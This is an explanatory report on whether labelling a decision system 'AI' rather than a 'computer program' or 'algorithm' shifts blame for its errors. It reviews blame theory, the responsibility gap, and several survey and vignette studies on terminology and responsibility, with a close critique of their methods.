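# Does calling a decision system "AI" change who gets blamed for its errors?

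## What does it mean to blame someone for a decision system's error?

Public bodies, banks, insurers and employers use software to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a hospital bed or a benefit payment. A decision system is any software that makes such a decision or recommends one to a human official, whatever technique it uses. All of these systems make mistakes. Researchers in psychology, law and philosophy have spent some twenty years studying whom people blame for those mistakes, and much of their work concerns systems that they call "artificial intelligence". But the same system could often go by several names. If people judge a mistake differently when they hear "AI" than when they hear "computer program", whoever chooses the name has some influence over who gets blamed.

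In an invented case, a woman applies to her city for help with the rent. She qualifies, but the city's system marks her as ineligible, a supervisor approves the refusal, and she falls two months behind on her rent. A journalist could attribute the refusal to a computer program, a statistical model or an AI.

### Program, model, AI

"Computer program" suggests rule-based software, which applies steps and conditions that people wrote in advance. For example, a programmer might write a rule that refuses applicants whose income is above a certain limit. The mistake might be a line of code that counts a one-off payment as monthly income, and somebody can find and fix that line.

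A statistical model, such as a credit score, is a formula whose weights come from past data. People choose the inputs (income, household size, earlier overpayments), a fitting procedure calculates how much each should count, and the city refuses everyone whose score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Anyone with access can read the weights, but there may be no faulty line, because the formula can be right about most applicants and wrong about this one.

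"AI" now usually means machine learning, a family of methods in which a program learns from data how to make decisions. In a neural network, what the program learns is spread across many weights that mean little individually, and engineers find out what the network does mainly by testing it.

None of these borders is firm. Logistic regression, which is widely used in credit scoring, appears in textbooks on both statistics and machine learning. Hand-written rules have also counted as AI. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) surveys the methods of artificial intelligence and includes expert systems, which reason from explicit rules that anyone can inspect and correct, alongside neural networks.

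Lawmakers have also struggled to define AI. The European Union's AI Act covers a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", as quoted in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) by ICCL, an Irish civil liberties group. The European Commission wrote *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) to help companies apply this definition. According to the law firm CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on the definition of AI systems*, the definition excludes systems that run on rules defined solely by people and some uses of linear and logistic regression. ICCL found the guidelines unclear. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), from the legal blog Data Protection Report, also found them unclear and saw no obvious logic in which examples count as AI and which don't.

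Companies also argue over what counts as AI or an algorithm. The American health insurer Cigna (2023) defended its PxDx claims process by saying it runs on software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", that matches billing codes. The class action covered in Fierce Healthcare's *Cigna hit with class action alleging it used an algorithm* took the opposite view. In computing, an algorithm ordinarily means any step-by-step procedure, so code matching is one, whether or not it is AI. Elizabeth Edwards, a health lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*, cautioned that outsiders know so little about claims software that they can hardly tell whether it is AI. She thinks very simple rules engines cause much of the harm.

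### Cause, blame and liability

Several parties helped cause the refusal: the company that built the system, the city that bought it, the supervisor who approved its output, and the system itself. Each is causally responsible, but that doesn't by itself make any of them blameworthy, since even a short circuit can be causally responsible for an outcome.

Blame is a moral judgement that someone is at fault for a bad outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) lists beliefs, emotions and sanctions among the reactions that blame may involve, and philosophers disagree about which are essential. Liability is a legal duty to pay or answer for harm, and it can exist without moral fault. An employer may have to pay for an employee's carelessness, and under strict product liability a manufacturer can owe damages without proof that it was negligent. So a city might owe a tenant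 money for a decision system's error even if nobody at the city was at fault.

Survey respondents separate cause, blame and liability less sharply than lawyers do. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, asked about 400 Americans how far they agreed with statements that attached different kinds of responsibility to whoever advised on or decided a bail case. These included statements that the adviser's decision led to the outcome, that the adviser should take the blame, and that the adviser should compensate those harmed. Agreement with these three kinds of statement tended to rise and fall together. Agreement about who had the task, the authority and the skill to do the job followed a different pattern. Holding a machine liable is also odd in practice, since present systems own nothing with which to compensate anybody.

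Anger is easy to confuse with blame, but people can be angry at things they don't blame, such as the weather. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, define blame as directed at a person and requiring a warrant, so it isn't acceptable to say "He deserves blame, but I can't tell you why." A tenant may curse a computer without holding it at fault in that sense. Asking people how much blame "the AI" deserves may not separate anger from blame. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, chose not to define blame for their participants because they wanted ordinary intuitions. That is reasonable, but it leaves some doubt about what a blame rating for a machine measures.

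### From a bad event to a blamed agent

The path model of blame, proposed by Malle and his co-authors, arranges a few questions in a nested order, so that the answer to one determines whether the next arises. People need not work through the questions consciously, and may skip ahead when they already know an answer. Changing a system's label might affect blame at any of these steps, and this report later discusses experiments that change only the wording.

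To blame someone, people first have to notice that a norm was violated, and here the norm is that eligible tenants get their benefit. Someone who hears "program" may think of a bug, which ought not to exist, while someone who hears "model" may think of an error rate that the city accepted when it bought the system. The tenant's loss is the same either way, but it looks less like a violation when the system is called a model.

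Observers next ask whether an agent caused the event. If none did, they may feel sad or angry but have no one to blame. In this model, an agent must also be eligible for moral judgement, meaning that the norm applies to it and that it can understand norms, remember them and deliberately adjust its behaviour. This is why people do not blame infants. Calling a system a "computer program" probably leads people to consider only whoever wrote or used it as a target for blame, while calling it "AI" may lead them to consider the system too.

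Whether people see a decision system as eligible for blame depends partly on mind perception, the extent to which they see it as having a mind. Mind perception has two dimensions. Agency is the apparent ability to think, plan and act, and experience is the apparent ability to feel, for instance pain or pleasure. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2023), in *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, stress that both are matters of degree, so people can see a machine as having more of a mind than a stone but less than a colleague. Agency looks like the dimension that matters for eligibility, but the direct evidence for a link is thin so far. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 American mock jurors divide the fault for accidents involving generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or actions on request. The fault that jurors assigned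 to the AI system correlated only weakly with how much agency (0.12) and experience (0.11) they saw in AI, and both estimates were compatible with zero. However, the jurors rated the AI systems they used in daily life, not the one in the accident, so the study could have missed a stronger link.

A simpler belief, whether a machine can be a proper target of blame at all, seems to matter more. In the first of three studies by Lima and colleagues on algorithmic harm, 209 people read about an AI system that rejected a job applicant. When explaining their rating of the machine, about 44% mentioned the developer or the company, often reasoning that people program and use such systems. This group blamed the machine less than the others did, but blamed the developer and the company about as much. Across the whole project, participants who thought a machine could not be a proper target gave it little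 blame, while those who thought it could be one blamed it about as much as they blamed the people. These findings are only correlations, because the researchers tried to change how autonomous the system appeared and failed.

Once an observer has identified an agent, they ask whether it acted intentionally. If it did, blame depends on the agent's reasons, which may justify the act or make it worse. Most system errors are unintentional at first, but some do not stay that way. If the city had known that its software turned away eligible tenants and kept using it to save money, the observer would weigh the city's reasons, and the software's label should make little difference.

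When an event is unintentional, the observer considers whether the agent had a duty to prevent it, and then whether the agent could have. Malle and colleagues expect duty to come first because it is usually easier to establish, often from a job title alone. In the job-applicant study, participants also rated how responsible each party was for making sure the decision was correct, on a scale from 0 to 6. The developer averaged 4.10, the company that used the system 4.03 and the AI system 2.66.

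Capacity is the ability to foresee an event and the physical ability to stop it. The supervisor who approved the refusal had a duty to check it. If she had forty seconds per case and saw only the word "ineligible", she had little capacity, and an observer who learns this should blame her less. Calling the system "AI" could also reduce blame without any such facts, by leading observers to think that nobody could have known what the system would do. But it could also increase blame on the city for choosing to buy an unpredictable system and using it to make decisions about people's rent.

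### The responsibility gap

The paper by Matthias mentioned above gives that thought about unforeseeable machines a well-known philosophical form. Matthias assumes that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. By supplying an operating manual, a manufacturer transfers control of a device to its operator, along with responsibility for it. Machines that learn after delivery disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines an office lift that adjusts itself to the building's traffic and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and a good deal of money is lost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and no passenger or caretaker chose it. Holding any of them responsible would be unjust, which leaves a gap in responsibility.

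He describes the loss of control as gradual. A programmer can explain every line of the conventional code she writes, and she is responsible for any error in it. With an expert system, she no longer sets the order in which the program draws its conclusions, but she can still read the rules. A neural network's knowledge can only be tested indirectly. A system that keeps learning in use will make mistakes as part of learning, and its designer has to allow them.

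Matthias partly concedes in a note that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning. One could also hold the city responsible for installing a system it could not check, whether or not it could have foreseen what would happen to one tenant. Matthias argues that society cannot do without these machines. If that is true, blaming people for deciding to use them seems less attractive, but the premise is doubtful for a benefit office, which used to manage with clerks and forms.

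The size of his gap depends on the technique. An expert system counts as "AI" in his own survey but leaves hardly any gap, and a neural network that stopped learning before the city installed it leaves a smaller gap than one that keeps changing. The label "AI" doesn't reliably indicate which technique a system uses or whether it is still learning, so the label alone doesn't justify concluding that nobody could have prevented the error.

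### How well the path model holds up

Nguyen and colleagues tested the model fairly directly. Their jurors answered yes-or-no questions about whether the victim, the user and the company running the AI had each helped cause the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it. The jurors then divided the fault among the three. When one party had more of these factors against it than another, it received at least as much fault in 84% of pairs, compared with 58% if the shares had been shuffled at random. When two parties had identical factors, their shares were within ten points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% by chance. So the model is good at predicting which party gets more of the fault but poor at predicting how much more. If a label changed the shares of fault but none of the yes-or-no answers, the model would not capture its effect.

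Some psychologists doubt that people judge the facts first and assign blame second. Alicke, Rogers and Taylor (2018), in *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?*, argue that people tend to blame automatically and then adjust their standards of evidence to fit. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to Malle and his co-authors, suggests that blame and causal reasoning may influence each other. If Alicke and his colleagues are right, a person who dislikes AI would blame the city first and then decide that it should have seen the error coming. An experimenter who asked about duty and foresight would be recording rationalisations.

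### What is being compared with what

Studies in this field make three comparisons that are easy to mix up.

Researchers most often compare a human with a machine. In the bail study by Lima and colleagues, the same participants judged a human adviser in some cases and an "AI program" in others. Any difference in how they judged the two could have many causes, since a human adviser has a salary, a career and a capacity for shame. The machine's advice came from COMPAS, a risk tool used in American courts that scores defendants from 1 to 10. The researchers turned scores of 5 or less into "grant bail" and the rest into "deny bail". Every participant read that the program was AI and none saw it called a "risk score", so the results cannot show whether the word "AI" mattered.

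Comparing two techniques, such as hand-written rules and a neural network, means comparing machines that really differ. People who blame the person who wrote the rules more than the person who trained the network may be justified, for the reasons Matthias gives.

To isolate the label's effect, a researcher has to keep the system, the refusal, the supervisor and the unpaid rent bill the same, and change only what the story calls the system. Any difference in judgement then comes from the label. Vignette experiments suit this purpose because randomly assigned groups read versions of a short story that differ in one feature and then give their judgements. Readers may infer from "AI" that the system taught itself, and that inference is part of the label's effect as long as the system itself stays the same. If the system also behaves differently in one version, a difference in judgement could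 come from the label or the behaviour.

### Ratings and shares

Even a clean comparison can mislead if the answer format affects the result. Suppose that, in the tenant's case, people rate each party's blame separately from 0 to 100. When the questionnaire calls the system a program, they give the supervisor 80, the city 60 and the machine 0. When it calls the system an AI, they give the machine 40 and leave the other two ratings unchanged. If the questionnaire had required the same opinions to add up to 100%, the supervisor's and the city's shares would have fallen, even though people blamed them as much as before.

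| Party | Rating, "program" | Rating, "AI" | Share, "program" | Share, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 80 | 80 | 57% | 44% |
| City | 60 | 60 | 43% | 33% |
| Machine | 0 | 40 | 0% | 22% |

The supervisor's share of the blame is 80 out of 140 (57%) in one case and 80 out of 180 (44%) in the other. Judged by shares, she and the city appear to have escaped part of their blame, which researchers call diffusion, but their ratings are unchanged. A share can also rise without any increase in blame. Nguyen and colleagues, who used shares, describe jurors who gave a victim 10%, the company that ran the AI 40%, the AI's user 35% and the AI 15%. Removing the AI and rescaling the other shares to total 100% raises the company's share to 47%, although nobody blames it more than before.

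Rating each person's blame separately fits moral blame better than dividing it into shares, because blame has no fixed total. If two guards each leave a door unlocked, and either door would have let the thief in, neither guard is less careless because the other was careless too. Damages do have a total, the victim's loss, so American jurors often have to divide fault into percentages. Shares are therefore the natural measure of who pays, but they can mislead about whether anyone is blamed less. To show diffusion of blame, a study needs to find that the supervisor's own blame rating falls, say from 80 to 65, when the study changes only the name of the system whose refusal she approved.

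## What do people think "AI" means, compared with "algorithm" or "computer program"?

A label can change who gets blamed only if it changes what people believe about the system. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) measured those beliefs in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*. They noticed that researchers used many names for decision systems, seldom gave a reason for their choice and often told participants little else about the system. One paper on medical advice used four descriptions, among them "a computer program" and "a well-trained algorithm". If each name suggests something different, the choice of name may explain some of the disagreement between studies.

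### Ten names with nothing attached

In their first study, Langer and colleagues gave each of 397 people one of ten terms, without explaining what the system did or where anyone used it. Participants rated statements about the term from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements covered six properties:

- tangibility: whether the term brings a clear picture or shape to mind
- complexity: whether the thing is hard to understand
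- controllability: whether humans can control it
- familiarity: whether people know it from everyday life
- human-likeness: whether it has a mind, intentions, free will, feelings and so on
- competence: whether it has great capabilities and can adapt to new situations

The table gives the average ratings. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from "artificial intelligence", after allowing for how much each participant liked technology.

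| Term | Tangible | Complex | Controllable | Familiar | Human-like | Competent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.89 | 3.76 | 3.52 | 2.98 | 2.39 | 4.01 |
| Algorithm | 2.41* | 3.66 | 3.69 | 3.26* | 1.97* | 3.74* |
| Automated system | 2.65 | 3.19* | 3.64 | 3.46* | 1.82* | 3.71* |
| Computer | 4.19* | 3.25* | 4.22* | 4.34* | 1.65* | 4.23 |
| Computer program | 2.91 | 3.51 | 3.91* | 3.80* | 1.76* | 4.10 |
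| Decision support system | 2.05* | 3.24* | 3.37 | 2.55* | 2.33 | 3.45* |
| Machine learning | 2.15* | 3.79 | 3.38 | 2.79 | 2.09* | 3.69* |
| Robot | 3.46* | 3.82 | 3.93* | 2.54* | 1.90* | 3.85 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 2.43* | 3.68 | 3.43 | 2.29* | 1.93* | 3.44* |
| Technical system | 2.50* | 3.60 | 3.78 | 3.54* | 1.74* | 3.88 |

Of the 54 comparisons with "artificial intelligence", 34 are significant. Chance alone would produce about three, so the names clearly do suggest different things.

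"AI" stands out most for human-likeness, where it scored significantly higher than every other term except "decision support system". But its score of 2.39 is below the midpoint of the scale. On average, people rejected the idea that AI has a mind, intentions or feelings, though less firmly than they did for a computer program. The scale mixes statements about agency, such as having intentions, with statements about experience, such as feeling emotions, so we can't tell from the score which of the two sets "AI" apart.

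People otherwise saw only modest differences between "AI" and "computer program". They found computer programs more familiar and more controllable, with a moderate gap in controllability of 0.41 points, or about 0.6 standard deviations. They rated the two about equally competent. "AI" seemed slightly more complex, but the difference of 0.28 points fell just short of statistical significance.

People rated "AI" as more competent (by 0.23 points) and more human-like (by 0.47) than "algorithm", but the two terms did not differ reliably in complexity or controllability. People also did not see AI as less controllable than machine learning or a statistical model.

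The controllability score is based on only two statements, that humans can control the thing and that "related processes" can be controlled. Langer and colleagues also asked whether the thing "acts independently", but left the answers out because they didn't fit well with the other two. For the same reason, they dropped the complexity scale's statement about being able to predict the results. Matthias's responsibility gap depends on independence and unpredictability, so the scores omit the beliefs that would matter most to his argument.

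### The same workplace with different decision-makers

For their second study, Langer and colleagues adapted a well-known vignette experiment by Min Kyung Lee, who had compared a human manager with "an algorithm", to test whether her choice of word had mattered. They had 622 people read about a decision-maker that either assigned a worker named Chris to check a machinery component or evaluated his performance. The decision-maker was either a human manager or a system given one of six names, which made 14 groups of 40 to 48 people. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how fair the decision was to Chris and how much they trusted the decision-maker to do the job well.

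| Decision-maker | Fairness, evaluation | Trust, evaluation | Fairness, assignment | Trust, assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human manager | 5.80 | 4.61 | 5.96 | 5.38 |
| Artificial intelligence | 3.00 | 2.48 | 5.62 | 4.94 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.06 | 5.73 | 4.73 |
| Automated system | 3.41 | 2.77 | 5.89 | 4.86 |
| Computer program | 3.15 | 2.66 | 5.91 | 5.28 |
| Robot | 3.38 | 3.04 | 5.67 | 5.14 |
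| Statistical model | 4.05 | 3.67 | 5.56 | 4.60 |

When the system evaluated a worker named Chris, "AI" received the lowest ratings for both fairness and trust. After controlling for participants' liking for technology, "algorithm" scored 0.72 points higher than "AI" on fairness and 0.56 higher on trust, while "statistical model" scored 1.00 and 1.13 higher. "Robot" scored 0.52 higher on trust but not reliably higher on fairness. "Automated system" and "computer program" did not differ significantly from "AI" on either measure. For "computer program" the gaps were only 0.15 on fairness and 0.19 on trust, so people disliked the idea of a computer program judging a worker about as much as the idea of an AI doing it.

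When the system only assigned work, the names made little difference. The statistical model lost its advantage over AI, and participants trusted it slightly less.

Participants also answered seven questions about procedural justice, such as whether the procedure was free of bias and whether Chris could appeal. Their answers did not differ reliably between "AI" and any other name in either task.

The task affected fairness ratings more than the system's name did. Ratings were 1.5 to 2.8 points higher for assignment than for evaluation, depending on the name, while the widest gap between any two names was about one point. Whether a human or a machine made the decision also mattered more than the name. In the evaluation story, every system scored at least 1.8 points below the human manager on fairness.

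Still, the choice of name could change a study's conclusion about whether people trust machines less than humans. In the assignment story, participants trusted an "algorithm" significantly less than a human manager (by 0.64 points), but the gap for a "computer program" was 0.10 and not significant.

The two studies also show that people's general impressions of a term poorly predict how much they trust a system with that label to make a particular decision. People gave "sophisticated statistical model" the lowest competence rating of all ten terms, yet "statistical model" was the system they trusted most to evaluate Chris. They may have pictured a formula that scores everyone the same way, though the researchers did not test this.

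### What these beliefs predict about blame

Langer and colleagues did not measure blame, and neither of their studies involved a mistake, so their results can only supply predictions about blame. The path model helps spell these out. Suppose a journalist writes about the tenant whose city wrongly refused her help with the rent, and calls the system "AI" instead of a "computer program".

Calling the system "AI" could lead people to place less blame on the supervisor who approved the refusal, or more on the city for choosing a system it couldn't control. If it did both, a questionnaire with questions only about "the people involved" might show no change.

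The controllability ratings modestly support either effect. People saw AI as somewhat harder to control than a computer program, but the ratings are about control by humans in general. A reader may believe that engineers can control a computer program but doubt that a hurried supervisor can. In that case, calling the program "AI" would do little to reduce the supervisor's blame.

Concerns about fairness could also lead readers to blame the city. Those who think it unfair for a system to judge a person object even before it makes an error. The workplace results suggest that this objection would be about as strong for "computer program" as for "AI", and weaker for "statistical model". It may also depend on what the system seems to be doing. Checking an income against a limit resembles assigning a maintenance job, where the system's name hardly mattered, while estimating whether an applicant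 is honest is closer to evaluating a worker.

Calling the system "AI" rather than a "computer program" could lead people to blame the machine more, as "AI" sounds more human-like. The effect would probably be modest, since most people would still start from the belief that the system has no mind. If the journalist's alternative word were "algorithm", the results would give little reason to expect a change in how much people blame the supervisor, because people did not consistently see AI as harder to control than an algorithm.

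The label can also affect whether people expect a system to repeat a mistake. In *How Terminology Affects Users’ Responses to System Failures*, Candrian and Scherer (2023) had 286 people forecast students' grades over 12 rounds with a system's help. Half read that the system was "AI" and half that it was "algorithmic", but everyone received identical forecasts, including one in the sixth round that was off by more than 20%. After that error, trust averaged 67 out of 100 in the AI group and 57 in the algorithm group. The algorithm group also thought a similar error was more likely to recur, by about 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. The two groups did not differ in how much control they thought the system had over the cause of the error.

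These results do not isolate the effect of the word "AI", because Candrian and Scherer also described each system's characteristics. Participants came away thinking that the AI learned and adapted while the algorithm repeated fixed rules. That description could entirely explain why they thought the AI was less likely to repeat an error. In a second study, 657 people forecast the prices of stocks or cryptocurrencies, and they again trusted the AI more than the algorithm after an error (67 against 63).

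If the name alone has a similar effect, it would matter most when a city keeps using its system after the first wrongful refusal. Officials who knowingly leave a faulty "algorithm" running would seem to accept that it will wrongly refuse more tenants, but if the system were called "AI", they might seem to be letting it learn, even if it stopped learning before they installed it.

### Has the meaning of "AI" changed?

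Langer and colleagues published their results in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their participants rated "AI" at 2.98 for familiarity, below "algorithm" and far below "computer program". Of their results, this rating is probably the most out of date. Many people who knew AI mainly from films and news stories have since used a chatbot, and the term may now make them think of one.

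Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, tracked some of this change in the United States. They surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, asked them for the best metaphor for how AI works, and analysed nearly 12,000 answers. The most common metaphors were a tool, a brain and a search engine. Over that time, people became less likely to compare AI to a computer or a search engine and more likely to compare it to a teacher, a friend or an assistant.

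The researchers scored how human-like each metaphor was by using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" fitted the sentence better than "it". By this measure, human-likeness rose by 34%. Warmth, meaning how friendly and well-intentioned AI seemed, rose by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. The measure of human-likeness is rather crude, because "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like even if the person only meant that AI explains things.

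The direction of change fits the idea that chatbots have made "AI" sound more like a person. But the surveys began after ChatGPT was already popular, so they can't show how far opinion had already moved since the 2022 study. Cheng and colleagues also asked only about AI. "Algorithm" may have come to sound more human-like too, in which case the gap between the two words may not have changed.

People who take "AI" to mean "chatbot" would not necessarily trust it more. *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (Chacon, Montecino and colleagues, 2026) compared several names for a system that gives advice. People preferred an "algorithm" to a "chatbot" and followed its advice more, both on a task with objective answers (predicting stock prices) and on a subjective one (measuring romantic attraction). In the first study, 115 people said which adviser they would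 prefer. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned 568 people to a name and a task and measured how far they moved from their first answer towards the advice.

This complicates Chacon's earlier suggestion that more human-sounding names could make people more comfortable with algorithms. Chacon compared a year of Twitter posts, subtracting the percentage of negative posts from the percentage of positive ones. The net score was 15% for "algorithm" and 6% for "chatbot", but 42% for "artificial intelligence" and 54% for "machine learning". Yet "chatbot" is fairly human-sounding, since it describes something that talks, and it did worse in both the posts and the experiments. Enthusiasm on Twitter is also a poor guide to whether people want a system to judge them, as the ratings for AI in Chris's evaluation suggest.

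Experience with AI might also make people harder to sway with words. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran a study between January and May 2026, reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. American participants read seven or eight pages about either large language models, the technology behind chatbots, or recommendation systems such as those of Netflix and Amazon. Some read a version that made the systems sound human, and others read a plainer one. One text said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer version referred only to "the mechanisms behind them". The plainer text on recommendation systems also said that it is companies that influence what people buy.

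Participants answered questions before and after reading. With results for both technologies combined, the human-like wording made no meaningful difference on 12 of 13 measures, including fear of losing control over AI and how responsible people held users, developers and the AI itself for harm. The result for the remaining measure was inconclusive. But a separate group, after reading articles about catastrophic risks from AI in a single sitting, had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing.

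Hou and colleagues varied the style of a description but kept the name of the technology much the same. Their result suggests that a journalist can write that the city's system "decided" or "thought" without much immediate effect on readers, but it doesn't show what happens when the journalist replaces "computer program" with "AI".

It is unclear whether the old differences between the terms have grown or shrunk. Familiar things can seem easy to control, and in 2022 people rated a computer highest on both familiarity and ease of control. More experience with AI might therefore have narrowed the gap between "AI" and "computer program", and made people less likely to excuse a supervisor because a system is called "AI", if they ever did. A more human-like image of AI could instead have widened the gap. The name could also mislead people in a new way. If a city used a short formula to check eligibility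 but called it "AI", tenants might imagine something like a chatbot reading their applications.

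## Does the same error draw different blame when the system is called AI?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which only a system's name changes and participants rate how much blame each party deserves for its error. Two experiments come close, one about a car crash in fog and one about offensive tweets. In both, the researchers changed more than the name, and in the second they asked people how much they liked a company instead of asking about blame. People's beliefs about "AI" suggest that the word could make a machine look slightly more blameworthy and its supervisor slightly less so.

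### A crash in the fog

Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, tested whether people hold an AI system responsible when it only gives warnings. They recruited 880 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed the answers of the 746 who passed their data quality checks. Each participant read one version of a short story in which a man called Alex drives in fog towards a stop sign. His new car has a driving assistant "powered by artificial intelligence", which scans the surroundings with radar and warns him of danger by speaking or by vibrating the steering wheel. Alex brakes in every version, either on the assistant's advice or, when he knows a wiring fault has disabled it, on instinct. The story ended in a crash with a car that had priority for 388 participants, and Alex avoided the crash for the other 358.

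Participants used a slider from −100 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree) to rate statements such as "Alex is responsible for the accident", and the same statement about the assistant. They rated Alex and the assistant separately, so a higher rating for one did not require a lower rating for the other.

After a crash, people rated Alex 28 points less responsible and the assistant 47 points more responsible when the assistant was working than when it was broken. When Alex avoided the crash, they rated him 43 points less responsible for the good outcome if the assistant was working, and the assistant 137 points more responsible. Longin and colleagues found the same pattern in separate ratings of blame, praise and causation. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or vibrated the wheel. Participants agreed that the assistant was a tool, whether or not it was working, so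 seeing it as a tool evidently didn't stop them from rating it as more responsible.

The 47-point gain started from a very low base. When the assistant was broken and Alex crashed, participants rated it 143 points below him. Alex's average could not exceed 100, so the broken assistant averaged at most −43, and the working one at most about 4. On average, people went from disagreeing that the assistant was responsible for the crash to being neutral at most.

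The assistant also made no mistake in this story. It warned Alex of a real danger, and he crashed anyway. Observers who follow the path model would struggle to name anything it should have done differently, except perhaps warn him sooner. The result therefore concerns a machine involved in an accident, which is quite different from the tenant's case, where the city's system made an error.

### The control story was about fog lights

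Longin and colleagues then ran a follow-up to check whether AI was the reason for the shift. Another 194 people read about a crash in which Alex's equipment was a set of fog lights with no AI, according to the full stories printed in the thesis behind the article, Longin (2023), *The Social Role of AI Advisers*. This is a much larger change than the article reports, since it describes the scenarios as the same ones with the AI label removed. Removing only the label would have made the follow-up almost exactly the missing experiment.

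In that version, very bright fog lights show Alex the outline of an approaching car, and he brakes but crashes. In the comparison story, a wiring fault has disabled the lights. Fog lights do not monitor the road, recognise a danger or advise the driver. To remove only the label, the researchers would have had to keep the radar, the warning and the vibrating steering wheel, and leave out the words "artificial intelligence".

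The table shows how responsibility for the crash changed when each device was working rather than broken. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, roughly the range of values that fit the data. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Rated party | AI assistant | Fog lights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | −28 (−38 to −17) | −17 (−29 to −6) | −11 (−26 to 4) |
| The device | +47 (38 to 58) | −14 (−28 to 0) | +61 (44 to 78) |

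Alex lost 28 points with the AI assistant and 17 with the fog lights, a difference of 11. The intervals around these losses imply standard errors (how much each estimate would vary from sample to sample) of about 5.2 and 5.9. For two independent samples, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, or about 7.9. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 15 points on either side of 11. So the AI assistant may have relieved Alex by up to 26 points more than the fog lights did, or by about 4 points less.

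The data do not reliably show that the driver's responsibility falls more with an AI assistant than with fog lights. Longin and colleagues concluded that it falls only when AI is involved, because the drop for Alex, the driver, was statistically significant with the AI assistant but not with the fog lights. But one drop can be significant and the other not even when the two barely differ.

Whether Alex's loss was significant with the fog lights depends on the method. The interval for his average ratings runs from −29 to −6, which excludes zero. The researchers' regression model, with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, gives an interval from −0.2 to 0.03, which includes zero. That type of model is designed for yes-or-no outcomes, and it probably overestimated the noise in the slider ratings. If its wider intervals are right, the difference between the two studies is even more uncertain.

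Working fog lights may have reduced the driver's responsibility because people think it careless to drive in fog with broken equipment. In both studies, when Alex's device is out of action, he knows it and sets off anyway. If participants reasoned this way, a driver who went without his equipment would look worse than one who used it, whatever the equipment was. Part of Alex's 28-point drop in responsibility would then have nothing to do with sharing responsibility with an AI.

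The 61-point difference between the devices is much too large to be chance, but the AI label may not be its cause. The AI assistant told Alex what to do, while the fog lights only lit the road, and people may hold an adviser more responsible than a light whatever the adviser is called. The researchers also recruited the two samples separately instead of randomly assigning people to read about the AI or the lights. This is a smaller worry than the change of device because the samples were similar in age and education.

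Longin and colleagues thought the word "assistant" was unlikely to have suggested an agent to their participants, since people treated the speaking version as no more responsible than the vibrating one. However, the stories called both versions an assistant, so comparing them provides little evidence about the word's effect. The word could have caused some of the effect that the researchers attribute to "AI".

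Like Alex, the tenant's supervisor acts on a machine's recommendation. The experiment gives some reason to expect that people would hold the system partly responsible, but no good reason to expect that they would blame the supervisor less if a journalist called it "AI" instead of a "computer program".

### Offensive tweets and a learning algorithm

Srinivasan and Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, studied how consumers react to a company after a harmful error. In one experiment, they told 310 participants that Twitter had shown some users the wrong tweets, including offensive ones. One group read that employees chose which tweets to display, another that algorithms did, and a third that machine learning algorithms did. Participants then rated Twitter on five scales, such as bad to good and harmful to beneficial.

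The average attitude to Twitter was 4.76 out of 7 when the error came from algorithms, 4.20 when it came from employees and 4.21 when it came from machine learning algorithms. So a company looked better if it could attribute its mistake to an algorithm, but not if the algorithm was one that learned. If blame followed a similar pattern, a city might harm itself by describing its benefit system as AI.

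But the wording changed more than the system's name, because the third group also read a sentence explaining that machine learning algorithms learn from past data and analyses to make their decisions. Readers may have reacted to that explanation instead of the term. Some may have supposed that Twitter had trained its system on offensive tweets and should have known what would happen. The path model places such judgements about a company's choices under duty and capacity.

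The effect was also fairly uncertain. The two algorithm groups differed by 0.55 points, or about 0.36 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.13 to 0.97 points. With about 100 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, but only about a 30% chance if the true difference were 0.2. In that case, any significant estimate would be at least 0.27 standard deviations and so would overstate the effect. Srinivasan and Abi ran this experiment before they began to preregister their studies, which means publicly committing to an analysis plan in advance.

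Attitude to a brand isn't the same as blame, and in another of their experiments the two were only loosely connected. 251 people read that Fiat Chrysler had recalled vehicles over a cruise control defect caused by either a computer algorithm or employees. They rated the company, and also how much agency the source of the error had and how responsible and blameworthy it was. Each extra point of responsibility for the source went with an attitude to the company that was 0.28 points lower. At that rate, explaining the 0.55-point gap in the Twitter experiment would take about two extra points of responsibility on a seven-point scale, an implausibly large change from one phrase and one sentence.

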